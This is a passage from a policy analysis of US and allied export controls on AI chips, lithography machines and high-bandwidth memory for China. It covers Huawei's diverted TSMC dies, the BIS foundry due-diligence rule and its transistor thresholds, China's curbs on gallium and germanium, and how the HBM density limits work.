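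This reply is only partly convincing, because a government can pay for a machine's development more easily than it can persuade chipmakers to use it. Fouquet says ASML kept nearly the whole Chinese market through a decade of state investment. That supports his view that sales preserve dependence, but it also means that four years of controls had not yet produced a serious rival. ASML could still sell many of its DUV machines in China during those years, however, so nobody has seen what a full ban would do.

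A second reply is that the protected market has not yet made Huawei much of a competitor. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the product plans that Nvidia and Huawei published that year. The best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and under those plans they would be 17 times as powerful by late 2027. Huawei's planned 2026 chips had less processing power than the one it was already selling. McGuire's explanation was that SMIC could not get the equipment to move beyond 7 nm.

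McGuire then multiplied each chip's performance by the number each company might make. Even if Huawei made twice as many chips in 2025 as the highest public estimate and kept expanding quickly, the total computing power of its chips would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. With more ordinary assumptions, it would fall from just under 3% to 1%. Shipment figures for the last quarter of 2025 put Huawei at about 4.5% of Nvidia, close to the generous case, though they measure computing power somewhat differently. This is good evidence that the controls have held Huawei back. It is weaker evidence on whether they will shorten China's dependence, because a company can fall behind for several years while its suppliers learn to make what it needs.

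China may also be protecting Huawei's market, since US permission to sell has not been enough to reopen it. After the US decided in December 2025 to allow sales of the H200 to China, Nvidia shipped some under licence, but they brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Nvidia said in a regulatory filing that Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling all the H200s its licences covered. McGuire had interpreted China's earlier refusal of the weaker H20 as a bargaining tactic to get better chips.

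Selling more chips to China would also have a drawback. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) estimated in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the recent change in US policy cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. McGuire calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than its own industry could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029.

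Huang's proposal to sell China finished accelerators would take customers from Huawei and leave the controls on factories and machines in place. Fouquet's proposal to sell China chipmaking machines would take customers from Chinese toolmakers but help SMIC make chips for Huawei. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that the US should sell China neither powerful chips nor chipmaking equipment.

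A ban on lithography sales may be worthwhile even if it leads China to replace foreign machines sooner. Suppose China would depend on foreign lithography for another 15 years if ASML kept selling to it, but for only eight if ASML stopped. The ban would end that dependence seven years earlier. But for a government that wants to keep Chinese developers short of computing power, the ban would produce eight years of shortage, while 15 years of uninterrupted sales would produce very little.

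Deciding whether to ban sales is harder for someone who wants there to be few suppliers when governments negotiate a treaty, since a ban could create new suppliers before the talks begin. But every machine sold equips a factory that inspectors would have to watch, which is why Barnett favours controls on equipment. The argument that bans encourage new suppliers is therefore a serious problem for plans that need the chokepoints to last, but a weaker objection to a policy that aims only to gain a few years.

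### British textile machinery

Several Chinese analysts expect upstream control to be temporary. In October 2026, Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology industry alliance, said he expected Chinese lithography machines to become more competitive between 2028 and 2030 (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). Ma Jihua, another analyst whom Zhang quotes, said the controls had limited the flow of some advanced equipment in the short term but had not stopped Chinese firms from advancing. There is some historical support for this view, such as Britain's failed attempt to keep its textile machinery at home.

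In the late eighteenth century Britain led the world in spinning cotton by machine. It had forbidden skilled workers to emigrate since 1719, and in 1774, five years after Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning frame appeared, Parliament also banned the export of tools for making cotton and linen cloth. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had served an apprenticeship in an English cotton mill, sailed to New York without declaring his trade. Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, already owned spinning machines, but nobody there could get them to work properly. Slater rebuilt the machinery largely from memory, with the help of local craftsmen, and it was spinning cotton by the end of 1790.

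The power loom reached the US next. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, toured British mills around 1811 and came home with a good idea of how the looms worked. His company had a version running in Massachusetts by 1814. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and the ban on exporting machinery in 1843, by which time mechanics in the US, France and Belgium had long been building their own machines. The machinery law lasted 69 years, but mechanised spinning had reached the US within 16 years of its passage.

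Chipmaking resembles early textile manufacturing in that much of the knowledge is in people's heads. Brown's machines were useless until Slater arrived. In 2017 SMIC made Liang Mong-song, a former research executive at TSMC, its joint chief executive, and two years later the company was producing 14 nm chips. The Americans also didn't need exact copies of British machines, as Lowell's loom showed, and a Chinese factory may likewise find its own route to a usable chip.

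The differences are large, however. A carpenter, a blacksmith and a clockmaker could build a spinning frame from local wood and metal. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts. Its mirrors, from the German company Zeiss, and its laser, from the German company Trumpf, each took many years to develop. Slater could remember most of what he needed, but no single engineer knows how to build an EUV machine, let alone a whole chip factory. A mill's own mechanics could repair its frames, while a chip factory relies on its machines' manufacturers for parts and servicing, which is why the MATCH Act covers servicing as well as sales.

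Chips also go out of date much faster. A spinning frame of a 20-year-old design could still make money in 1790. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs at 16-bit arithmetic has doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, a chip five years behind is slower by a factor of

$$2^{5/1.43} \approx 11$$

so a country that copies successfully may still be far behind when it finishes. That helps a government preserve a lead, though old chips in sufficient numbers could still provide a dangerous capability.

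The Cold War may be a better comparison. From 1949 to 1994, the US and its allies coordinated their restrictions on exports to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. Soviet planners decided in the late 1960s to copy IBM's System/360 computers, and Soviet computing stayed years behind. Some restricted equipment still got through, including Japanese machine tools sold in the early 1980s that the Soviet Union used to make submarine propellers. The effect of the restrictions is hard to separate from that of central planning, and China today has a far stronger electronics industry than the Soviet Union ever had. Still, the case shows that controls on complex equipment can coexist with a long technological lag, which the textile example alone would not suggest.

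The other historical lesson critics draw is about smuggling. Ball argues that restricting a desirable physical good always leads to illicit trade, which then forces governments to widen the restrictions. By his account, the Biden administration began by restricting a narrow range of products for China in 2022, and within about two years it had moved on to rules for advanced chips and large data centres around the world. Even Huang, in the *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, said he had come to see that no company can stop smuggling alone.

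Smuggling is partly an argument for moving controls upstream, because accelerators can be hidden in ordinary freight, while an EUV machine is about the size of a bus and needs the manufacturer's engineers to install it. But upstream controls can also be evaded without smuggling a machine into China. According to McGuire, TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies for Huawei's accelerators in 2023 and 2024.

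### What hardware control can do at home

Ball's separate objection would hold even if China never made an advanced chip. Governments have mostly used their control of hardware to deny it to someone. But a government that wants rules for its own AI industry wants developers to build and run their models carefully. It doesn't want to deny them chips, and a lawful owner can use the same accelerator well or badly.

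Ball writes that rules for the most advanced AI might require developers to check their training data for security problems, make models harder to manipulate, watch for illicit requests and let the government test models before release. Only the developer can take the main responsibility for these tasks, so Ball would have private bodies, under government supervision, certify developers that volunteer for oversight. In return, those developers would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. He concludes that compute governance "simply is not suitable" for a broad domestic system of this kind.

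Ball considers one way around the problem, which is to add a second processor to each accelerator to check the main one's computations for malicious uses. This would help most with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because their developers cannot see what users do with them. But Ball thinks it would be at least a government-mandated security hole in every advanced AI chip, and at worst a means of watching all AI computing. He points to the Chinese hackers who broke into American telephone networks in 2024, partly through wiretapping systems that US law required. Users could also move to hardware without the extra processor, since fairly sophisticated models already run on ordinary computers.

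Supporters of hardware rules reply that the rules need not accomplish all of this. Location reporting, for instance, reveals where a chip is but not what its owner computes, so Ball's worries about surveillance apply to it much less. A regulator can use records of who owns large numbers of chips to identify which companies to ask about their models. Ball accepts a modest version of the idea, in which companies that want to build large data centres get faster federal permits if they meet strict cybersecurity requirements.

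A government has less need of such help at home, though. By Ball's own account, the firms that build the most advanced models are few and easy for the law to find, and a government can write rules for them directly. Chip records would be more useful for finding a developer that nobody knows about, but the government would still have to decide what to require of it. The objection is a good argument against basing domestic AI rules in general on foundries and memory makers, but it doesn't apply to using them to enforce an embargo or check compliance with a treaty.

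Ball thinks embargoes have a similar limit. He notes that some leading supporters of export controls agree the controls will not stop China from training a few advanced models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had partly shown by early 2025. They hope instead to deny China the chips it would need to use AI throughout its economy. A hardware shortage may therefore not prevent China from training a single model that works as a weapon.

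### China's curbs on chip materials

China, like the US and its allies, can also apply pressure upstream. It refines nearly all of the world's primary gallium and more than half of the world's germanium. Manufacturers use gallium in radio and power chips, and germanium in optical fibre, infrared lenses and some fast chips. China began requiring export licences for both metals in August 2023.

In December 2024, a day after the US announced new controls on HBM and chipmaking equipment, China's Ministry of Commerce tightened its own export controls with Announcement No. 46. It banned exports of dual-use items, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, to American military users. It also banned nearly all exports to the US of dual-use items related to gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, and imposed stricter checks on graphite.

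The ministry suspended the second clause for a year in November 2025, during a trade truce. On 24 November 2026 it extended the suspension until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The new term roughly matches that of the truce, according to analysts cited in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese institute for trade policy, called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The ban on military users stayed in force. American buyers can therefore import the metals again, but the extension guarantees this for only two months.

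China has also tried a rule that works much like the foreign direct product rule. In October 2025 it claimed authority over some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, lasers and polishing materials. It also announced that it would review uses in advanced chipmaking case by case. China suspended the rule in November as part of the truce. The US in turn suspended for a year a six-week-old rule that extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, but it kept its main controls on HBM and chipmaking machines. China's control of materials was evidently enough to win a fairly small concession on export controls.

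How much more China could win by restricting gallium and germanium depends on how easily other countries can replace them. Gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, and germanium comes mostly from zinc refining and coal. Several other countries have produced gallium in the past, and a new plant is far cheaper and simpler to build than an advanced foundry. The world produces less than a thousand tonnes of primary gallium a year, so a government could also stockpile it. The incentive argument applies to China too, probably more strongly than to ASML, because every threat to cut off gallium gives other countries a reason to refine their own.

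A new refinery would still take years, and private investors may hesitate while a suspension keeps cheap Chinese metal on the market. Announcement No. 46 applies to exports to the US, while most of the factories that matter for accelerators are in Taiwan and South Korea. China would have to widen its curbs to threaten those factories directly, as the 2025 rare-earth rule would have done. The threat is strong enough to make the US and its allies more cautious about new controls over the next few years, but it is unlikely to give China leverage as lasting as the Netherlands has through ASML.

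### Where the two sides disagree on the facts

Some of the dispute is about aims, such as whether a few years' delay is worth a stronger Chinese industry afterwards. Four of the disagreements, however, are about facts:

1. **Can foundries screen designs?** Upstream control needs TSMC and its competitors to recognise an accelerator, and the customer behind it, before they make the dies. If they can't, a restricted designer can order through someone else.
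2. **Can governments withhold high-bandwidth memory, and can China replace it?** Supporters of control expect a shortage of HBM to limit Chinese accelerators even when the logic dies are available. Critics expect stockpiles, Chinese memory makers or designs without HBM to fill the gap.
3. **Can China make advanced logic chips without EUV machines?** What matters is the number of working dies and their cost, since a foundry can produce a few impressive chips without being able to supply a large AI industry.
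4. **Will the allied governments hold together?** American law reaches many foreign factories, but the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have their own companies to protect, and the Dutch government already objects to the MATCH Act.

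## Whether a foundry can tell which designs to refuse

In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made logic dies for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, although Huawei had been under a strict American export ban since 2020. Sophgo, a Chinese design firm, ordered the chips, presented them as its own products and then passed them on to Huawei. In October 2024, researchers at TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart, found a TSMC die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C. The House Select Committee on China (2026), which is pressing BIS for stricter enforcement, described these orders in an August 2026 letter.

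SemiAnalysis estimated that about 2.9 million dies reached Huawei this way, close to McGuire's figure, though both are outsiders' estimates. The committee's letter, which also relies on SemiAnalysis, values the wafers at roughly $500 million, or about $170 per die. The 910C uses two of these dies, so 2.9 million would make about 1.45 million accelerators if none were lost in packaging. Huawei could therefore keep building accelerators from its stockpile after TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which helps explain why it did not depend heavily on SMIC until later.

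According to the same letter, TSMC faced a potential penalty of $1 billion, about twice the value of the wafers, and has cut ties with other firms over similar concerns. The penalty was still only a possibility nearly two years after TechInsights' discovery. According to *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, penalties for breaking export controls are rising in general, while the government has cut back on training companies to comply.

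If one of TSMC's hundreds of customers was able to get Huawei millions of dies by giving a false description, a government that controls chips through TSMC needs a way to catch other false descriptions.

### Why a foundry may not know what it is making

Since October 2023, BIS had treated an order for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM as a "red flag". A foundry that received such an order had to find out who would use the product and where, and ask BIS for guidance or a licence if it still had doubts.

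BIS (2025) gave several reasons why the approach it replaced in January 2025 had not worked well enough. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors are powerful enough to need a licence, and the red flag did not help foundries identify those. Customers could also lie about a chip's performance, and a foundry might have trouble checking. Its contract could forbid it to examine the customer's design file, and even an engineer with the file may find it hard to work out how fast the chip will be.

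Packaging made it even harder for a foundry to tell which designs to refuse, because a customer could order dies just below the transistor limit and pay another company to combine them into a much more powerful product. HBM is also added during packaging, so a foundry that ships bare dies cannot tell whether the finished product will contain any.

BIS concluded that the rule should depend on facts that companies in the supply chain can check for themselves. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it used and can estimate how many transistors a die holds. The company that packages the dies knows how many go into each product.

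### How the January 2025 rule works

The foundry due diligence rule, as the industry calls it, took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from 31 January. It covers logic chips made at the 16/14 nm node or below, and any others with non-planar transistors, whose channels stand up from the silicon surface. Foundries have made such chips for about a decade, so the rule covers many processors for phones, televisions and cars.

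A foundry or packaging company that wants to export one of these chips must presume that it is a controlled data-centre chip. As BIS designed the rule, this meant getting a licence for any destination in the world unless the company could rebut the presumption. It can do so in three ways:

1. An approved or authorised designer drew up the chip.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (a group that includes China), and attests that the finished package has few enough transistors.
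3. A packaging company on BIS's approved list packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

"Few enough" means fewer than 30 billion transistors. If the package has no HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. BIS doesn't mention 2028 in its explanation, but the limit that year is presumably still 35 billion. The limit stays at 30 billion for packages with HBM, because HBM is a good sign that the chip is meant for AI.

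The packaging routes are for chips too small to fall under the controls. The designer route also works for large chips, but it doesn't exempt them from the controls. For example, TSMC can accept Nvidia's own account of what it has designed, but Nvidia's accelerators still need a licence to go to China.

BIS began with 33 approved designers, 25 of them American. They include Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet, as well as their design partners Broadcom and Marvell. Some, such as Boeing and the payments company Block, have little to do with AI hardware. The first list of approved packaging companies had 24 names, including TSMC, Samsung, Intel and the Taiwanese firm ASE.

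Authorised designers are companies that BIS has not vetted but considers fairly safe because of where they are. They must have their headquarters in Taiwan or in a country on either of two American lists of export-control partners, and no parent company in Macau or an embargoed country. In exchange, the designer must give the foundry information about itself. The foundry sends this to BIS every quarter, along with the names and quantities of the chips it sold. The foundry also fills in a vetting form and must look into anything suspicious, such as a customer that seems to be overpaying or a freight company named as the final destination.

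These reports give BIS a record of the chips but don't stop a sale in advance. The first report covered the three months to 30 April 2025 and was due on 31 May, so BIS could take four months to learn of a sale made at the start of the period. If the Huawei diversion was spread evenly over two years, TSMC made nearly half a million of the diverted dies every four months.

BIS meant authorised status to be temporary. Under the original rule, a designer would keep it after 13 April 2026 only by applying for approval, and then only for 180 days. Six days before that deadline, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December 2026, to give designers more time to apply and officials more time to process applications. The law firm ArentFox Schiff reads the original rule as counting the 180 days from the application,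 so a company that applies on the last day of 2026 would keep its status until 29 June 2027. If BIS has not approved it by then, the company would have to rely on a packaging route or get a licence.

### Counting transistors

The rule doesn't ask anyone to count the transistors in a die. It defines an approximate count, the area of the die multiplied by the number of transistors that the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre:

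$$N \approx d \times A$$

With a process that fits 100 million transistors into a square millimetre, 300 square millimetres of silicon comes to

$$100{,}000{,}000 \times 300 = 30 \text{ billion}$$

which is exactly the limit. The companies add up the dies in a package, so two dies of 150 square millimetres reach it as surely as one of 300.

How much silicon a designer can use therefore depends heavily on the process. The table compares three densities. The lowest is roughly that of a 16 nm process, the middle one is a little below that of SMIC's best mass-produced process, and the highest is that of TSMC's N3P.

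| Transistors per square millimetre | Silicon at 30 billion | Silicon at 35 billion | Silicon at 40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 1,000 mm² | 1,167 mm² | 1,333 mm² |
| 100 million | 300 mm² | 350 mm² | 400 mm² |
| 224 million | 134 mm² | 156 mm² | 179 mm² |

No single die made on a 16 nm process can be large enough to reach the limit, but on N3P a die the size of a large fingernail is enough. A phone processor of 100 square millimetres would count as having 22 billion transistors and pass, but a bigger chip for a laptop or a car could easily fail even if it had nothing to do with AI. BIS may have planned the higher limits for 2027 and 2029 with such chips in mind, since ordinary processors gain transistors with each new process.

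The rule would have caught Sophgo's orders. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have become an approved or authorised designer, so TSMC would have needed an attestation about the finished package. The dies measured about 665 square millimetres. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, each die would have counted as having 66.5 billion transistors, more than twice the limit, even before Huawei put two of them in one package. No packaging company could have truthfully given the attestation, whatever Sophgo claimed about the chip's speed.

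A smaller design could still get through. Huawei could have a front company order dies of 290 square millimetres, each in its own package, and an approved firm could truthfully report 29 billion transistors. Huawei would need more than two of these dies to match the transistor count of one of the dies from Sophgo, and they would have to exchange data between packages, which is slower than within one. BIS considers a chip below the transistor limit very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip. The limit on HBM sales to China since December 2024 makes this harder still, because Huawei could not simply buy the memory to go with the dies.

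The designer route is probably the greater weakness. If a foundry accepts a customer as an authorised designer, nobody has to count the transistors. Until the end of 2026, a company in Taiwan or a partner country can get this status without being vetted by the US government, provided it has no Chinese parent and agrees to the reports. A front company would hide its Chinese owner, as Sophgo hid its real customer. The foundry would have to spot the deception by checking the company's background. That kind of check failed before, although the vetting form and the reports should now make it more thorough.

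### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members earn more than 99% of the American chip industry's revenue, asked for several changes to the rule in March 2025. Most concerned chips that it thought the rule should never have covered.

The association's main request was an exemption for chips with fewer than ten billion transistors, which it considered unlikely to be used for training AI. But BIS's own account of packaging implies that someone could buy four such dies and join them into a package with nearly 40 billion. The association anticipated this objection and suggested that BIS could, if worried, exempt only chips without HBM or an equivalent, such as direct connections between dies. With that condition the exemption looks sensible, since it would spare foundries much paperwork on small chips that would be awkward to turn into an accelerator.

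The association also wanted an exemption for wafers that several designers share to make prototypes, which typically produce a few hundred dies of each design. As a fallback, it proposed a ceiling of 600 bare dies or ten wafers per customer in each production run. Six hundred dies is about 0.02% of the number that reached Huawei, so the risk from one run is tiny. But a limit per run would not stop a customer from placing hundreds of small orders, so BIS would have to prevent that another way. The association made a similar request for test chips that a foundry makes only to check its own processes.

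The timing of the attestation is a more awkward problem. When a designer is neither approved nor authorised, the foundry needs the packaging company's attestation before it can ship the wafers to be packaged. At that point there is no finished product to inspect, so the packaging company can only attest to the plan for it, using technical details from the foundry. The association therefore wanted BIS to drop the requirement when a foundry ships to an approved packaging company, but the foundry would then have no advance confirmation that the package will stay below the limit. A second attestation after packaging would deal with the problem better, though it would add another step for the companies.

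The association also asked BIS to leave "dummy" transistors, which do no computing, out of the count. Designers add them to keep the surface of the die even during manufacturing, which reduces defects. But adding or removing them doesn't change the approximate count, which depends only on area and the density of the process. A better objection is that the formula treats every part of a die as if it were packed as tightly as possible, so it overstates the number of working transistors. BIS could correct for that by accepting the designer's own count, but it would then be trusting the customer again.

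Finally, the association wanted foreign subsidiaries of approved American companies to share their parents' status. Otherwise, it argued, foreign packaging companies would take the business and national security would gain nothing. BIS adopted none of these requests in its April 2026 amendment, which changed only the dates.

### The rule in late 2026

For more than a year, it was unclear whether the rule still had full legal force. It depended on a worldwide licence requirement for controlled AI chips, which came from a separate regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, that BIS had issued the same week. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. A foundry could then argue that it no longer needed a licence to send bare dies to an unvetted designer outside China. If so, presuming the dies to be AI chips would have had little effect.

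Foundries do not seem to have taken advantage of this. The House Select Committee on China wrote in August 2026 that, to its knowledge, TSMC and the others had followed the rule since it took effect. The law firm Miller & Chevalier also treated it as in force in mid-2026. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, still asked BIS to settle the matter. He suggested either guidance confirming the worldwide requirement for foundries, or a new rule that would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and could set a separate worldwide requirement for foundries.

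BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule issued in November, formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide licence requirement, but kept the presumption for foundries and packaging companies. It also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the destinations where advanced AI chips require a licence, because of the risk that buyers there would pass the chips on. Designers in destinations that require a licence now have fewer ways to rebut the presumption.

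The change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorised, and the routes that remain depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based, according to Morrison Foerster's client guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). In the South Korean newspaper ETNews, 이's *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (2026) describes a sharp cut in the "fast track" through approved packaging companies. It explains that the US wants to stop Chinese firms from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in third countries, and that Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies could lose business as a result.

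The new rule took effect on 19 November. Within days, TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese chip designers (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*). Foundries can no longer rely on a customer's specifications to judge what a chip can do, so designers have to prove that their chips comply. The pause threatens supplies of chips for smartphones, televisions and cars, some of which are made on ten-year-old processes.

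If the report is right, TSMC was unsure about individual designs and so paused shipments to a whole group of customers. That makes another case like Sophgo's less likely, but it also holds up chips that have nothing to do with AI. The pause may be brief, since TSMC could resume shipments as designers provide evidence, and BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. But if screening regularly stops the supply of ordinary chips, Chinese designers of phone and car chips will have a good reason to move their orders to SMIC.

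### Established designers and newcomers

The rule favors companies that BIS already knows. When BIS chose the first approved designers, it considered whether a company had a long history of buying advanced chips and a good record of complying with export controls. It promised to apply the same criteria to later applicants. A start-up has no long history of buying chips, even if its owner is honest and its design is promising. Of the two companies that tried to build accelerators without HBM, Cerebras was on the first list and Groq was not.

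The disadvantage is greater for new designers of accelerators than of phone chips. The designer of a small phone chip can use one of the packaging routes if it is in a country where they are still open. A competitive accelerator will have far more than 30 billion transistors, so its designer needs approved or authorised status, or the foundry needs a licence wherever the law requires one. Either way, whether the company can get its chips made depends partly on BIS.

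Newcomers can still apply to BIS for approval. They need only have designed chips already or have credible plans to do so, and if refused, they can apply again or seek a licence. In April 2026, BIS expected the later deadline to bring in 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers, on top of the original 33. The end of the worldwide licence requirement may also help designers in partner countries. But Chinese companies can never be approved, and an honest newcomer in Malaysia or Brazil now faces more obstacles because of where it is based.

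How many firms design chips matters even to a government that controls the foundries. TSMC can measure a die, but it cannot tell from the measurement whether an unfamiliar company is ordering it for Huawei. BIS has responded by vetting designers and treating unknown ones with suspicion, so each new firm adds to the number it has to investigate. Approving only a few companies would keep that work manageable but protect Nvidia and the other established designers from competition, while approving many would raise the risk that one of them is a front.

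## Whether memory can be withheld: the December 2024 HBM controls

By the time TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, Huawei had logic dies for about 1.45 million accelerators. Each accelerator still needed eight stacks of HBM, and most of Huawei's HBM came from Samsung, partly through other Chinese firms. To screen a sale, a memory maker mainly has to know who is buying and where the stacks will go. Unlike a foundry, it doesn't have to work out what an unfamiliar design will do, because it sells HBM separately and almost all of it goes into accelerators.

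The early American controls, issued in October 2022 and October 2023, restricted advanced processors for all of China but advanced memory only for certain users and uses, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. Huawei was banned from buying HBM, but another Chinese company could buy it and pass it on. A countrywide rule removes the need to find out which buyers are acting for Huawei.

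BIS announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 to slow China's efforts to produce its own AI chips. It explained in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that accelerators designed in China relied on imported HBM.

Samsung had the most to lose from the controls. Ray Wang's *Export Controls and HBM*, written just after the announcement, put China's share of Samsung's 2024 HBM revenue at 20%. SK Hynix and Micron sold mostly to Nvidia and other customers outside China.

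### What needs a licence

The rule requires a licence to send HBM to Macau or to any of 24 countries, including China, Iran and Russia. Companies headquartered in those places need one wherever they take delivery, so Huawei cannot avoid the rule by buying through a subsidiary in Vietnam. BIS presumes that it will refuse a licence if the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in one of these places, and that it will grant one otherwise.

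Samsung and SK Hynix are South Korean, but they make all their chips with American machines, so the foreign direct product rule gives the US jurisdiction over their sales. Without that rule, the HBM controls would have applied only to Micron.

BIS defined the memory it wanted to control by its "memory bandwidth density":

$$\text{density} = \frac{B}{A}$$

where *B* is the bandwidth of the stack in gigabytes per second and *A* is the area it covers in square millimetres. A stack needs a licence if the result is greater than 2. BIS could have set a limit on bandwidth alone, but then a memory maker could have offered stacks with half the bandwidth and half the area, and a chip designer could have used twice as many at little extra cost. Halving both leaves the density unchanged.

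An early HBM2 stack has 1,024 data connections running at 2 gigabits per second, which gives 256 gigabytes per second. SK Hynix's version measures about 7.75 by 11.87 millimetres, or 92 square millimetres, so its density is

$$\frac{256}{92} \approx 2.8$$

An HBM3E stack delivers 1,254 gigabytes per second and is roughly 11 millimetres on each side, or 121 square millimetres:

$$\frac{1{,}254}{121} \approx 10.4$$

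A stack's exact dimensions make little difference to whether it needs a licence. The table shows how large a stack of each generation would have to be for its density to fall to 2, and to 3.3, a second limit in the rule. The bandwidths come from Ma and Patterson, and the HBM2 figure is for a faster version than the one above.

| Generation | Bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Area at a density of 2 | Area at a density of 3.3 |
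|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 307 | 154 mm² | 93 mm² |
| HBM2E | 461 | 231 mm² | 140 mm² |
| HBM3 | 819 | 410 mm² | 248 mm² |
| HBM3E | 1,254 | 627 mm² | 380 mm² |

Real stacks cover about 90 to 120 square millimetres, so all of these generations are above 2. BIS also found that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold. Other memory is far below it. A GDDR6 chip, the type in many graphics cards, delivers about 64 gigabytes per second from a package of 168 square millimetres, a density of 0.4. The definition also applies to stacks that don't follow the industry's HBM standards, including custom designs.

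### The exceptions

The country-wide controls begin at a density of 2, but stacks below 3.3 can go to China without an individual licence under strict conditions. BIS makes no such exception from 3.3 up, and CSIS calls that figure the threshold for the controls. US officials told CSIS that they meant to allow HBM2 and block everything newer. By the figures above, the slower HBM2 qualifies easily, but the faster version, at 3.34, is slightly too dense. HBM2E, which makes up most of Huawei's stockpile, is clearly too dense.

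The seller must have its headquarters in the US or a close partner country. It has to sell directly to the designer of the finished chip and ship directly to the packaging plant. The finished chip must stay below the limits for controlled AI chips. If the plant belongs to an American or allied company, it confirms in writing that it packaged the memory and sent the product to the named designer. Any other plant has to send the packaged chips back to the seller, which counts the memory stacks. If the count is off by more than 1%, the seller must stop supplying the plant and the designer until it has an explanation. If it can't find one, it must report the discrepancy to BIS within 60 days of noticing it.

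These checks are much simpler than the ones BIS asks of foundries, because they involve comparing how many memory stacks went out with how many came back, rather than estimating a chip's speed. But the checks apply only to an old type of memory, and BIS expected about ten reports a year.

BIS also expanded a temporary general licence to cover HBM, to give companies time to adjust. Companies from outside China and the other restricted countries can continue to assemble, test and distribute HBM products in those countries if the final users are elsewhere. HBM built into ordinary consumer electronics can go to users anywhere. The licence covers HBM until 31 December 2026, a date also given in *REVISION BIS LICENSE TYPE C65* (2024), a notice to companies that file export declarations. If BIS lets it expire, these companies will need individual licences. Since BIS presumes approval for non-Chinese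 companies, they would probably face delays rather than a ban.

### Memory inside a finished chip

The HBM rule no longer applies once a stack is packaged with a processor. The limits on finished accelerators then apply, and BIS considered those sufficient. BIS specified that the logic die at the bottom of every HBM stack does not by itself make the stack a finished processor.

In December 2024 this distinction let Nvidia keep selling China the H20, an accelerator it had weakened to comply with the 2023 controls. The H20 contained HBM3, a newer generation than the HBM2E Chinese chip designers could no longer import. The distinction became more important in January 2026, when BIS (2026) began to consider licences for more powerful chips case by case. A chip qualifies if its processing power is below a set limit and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Morgan Lewis'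 *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

An H200 has six stacks of HBM3E, so the three million H200s in McGuire's calculation would bring 18 million stacks into China. That is more than the highest estimate of what Chinese firms stockpiled before the 2024 controls, and HBM3E is much better than the memory they stockpiled. The stacks would be attached to Nvidia's processors, so they wouldn't help Huawei make accelerators, but Chinese AI developers would get the bandwidth. Few H200s have reached China so far.

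AI Frontiers argues that the HBM controls support the H200 policy. The US partly hopes that Chinese companies will choose American chips over Huawei's, and they are more likely to do so while a memory shortage limits what Huawei can make. This is reasonable if the aim is to hold back Huawei, but selling H200s to Chinese developers partly offsets the HBM rule if the aim is to keep computing power from them.

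Several Taiwanese companies also reportedly diverted HBM to China in late 2024 and early 2025, after packaging it with processors. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), concluded that the diversion had stopped, since the companies' revenues had returned to normal, and AI Frontiers repeats that judgement. Revenue is only indirect evidence, and the report allowed that there could be other sources of HBM. Epoch AI assumes that some smuggling continued in 2026, enough for about 80,000 accelerators, but calls its estimate highly speculative.

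### The stockpile

Companies did not have to comply with the HBM rule until 31 December 2024, four weeks after BIS announced it. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China in that time. They estimate that Samsung sold China 11.4 million stacks directly in all, and that China bought 13 million in total, including those from other suppliers and through indirect routes. Samsung was having trouble selling its HBM for use in Western accelerators, so it had spare memory and a reason to sell it quickly.

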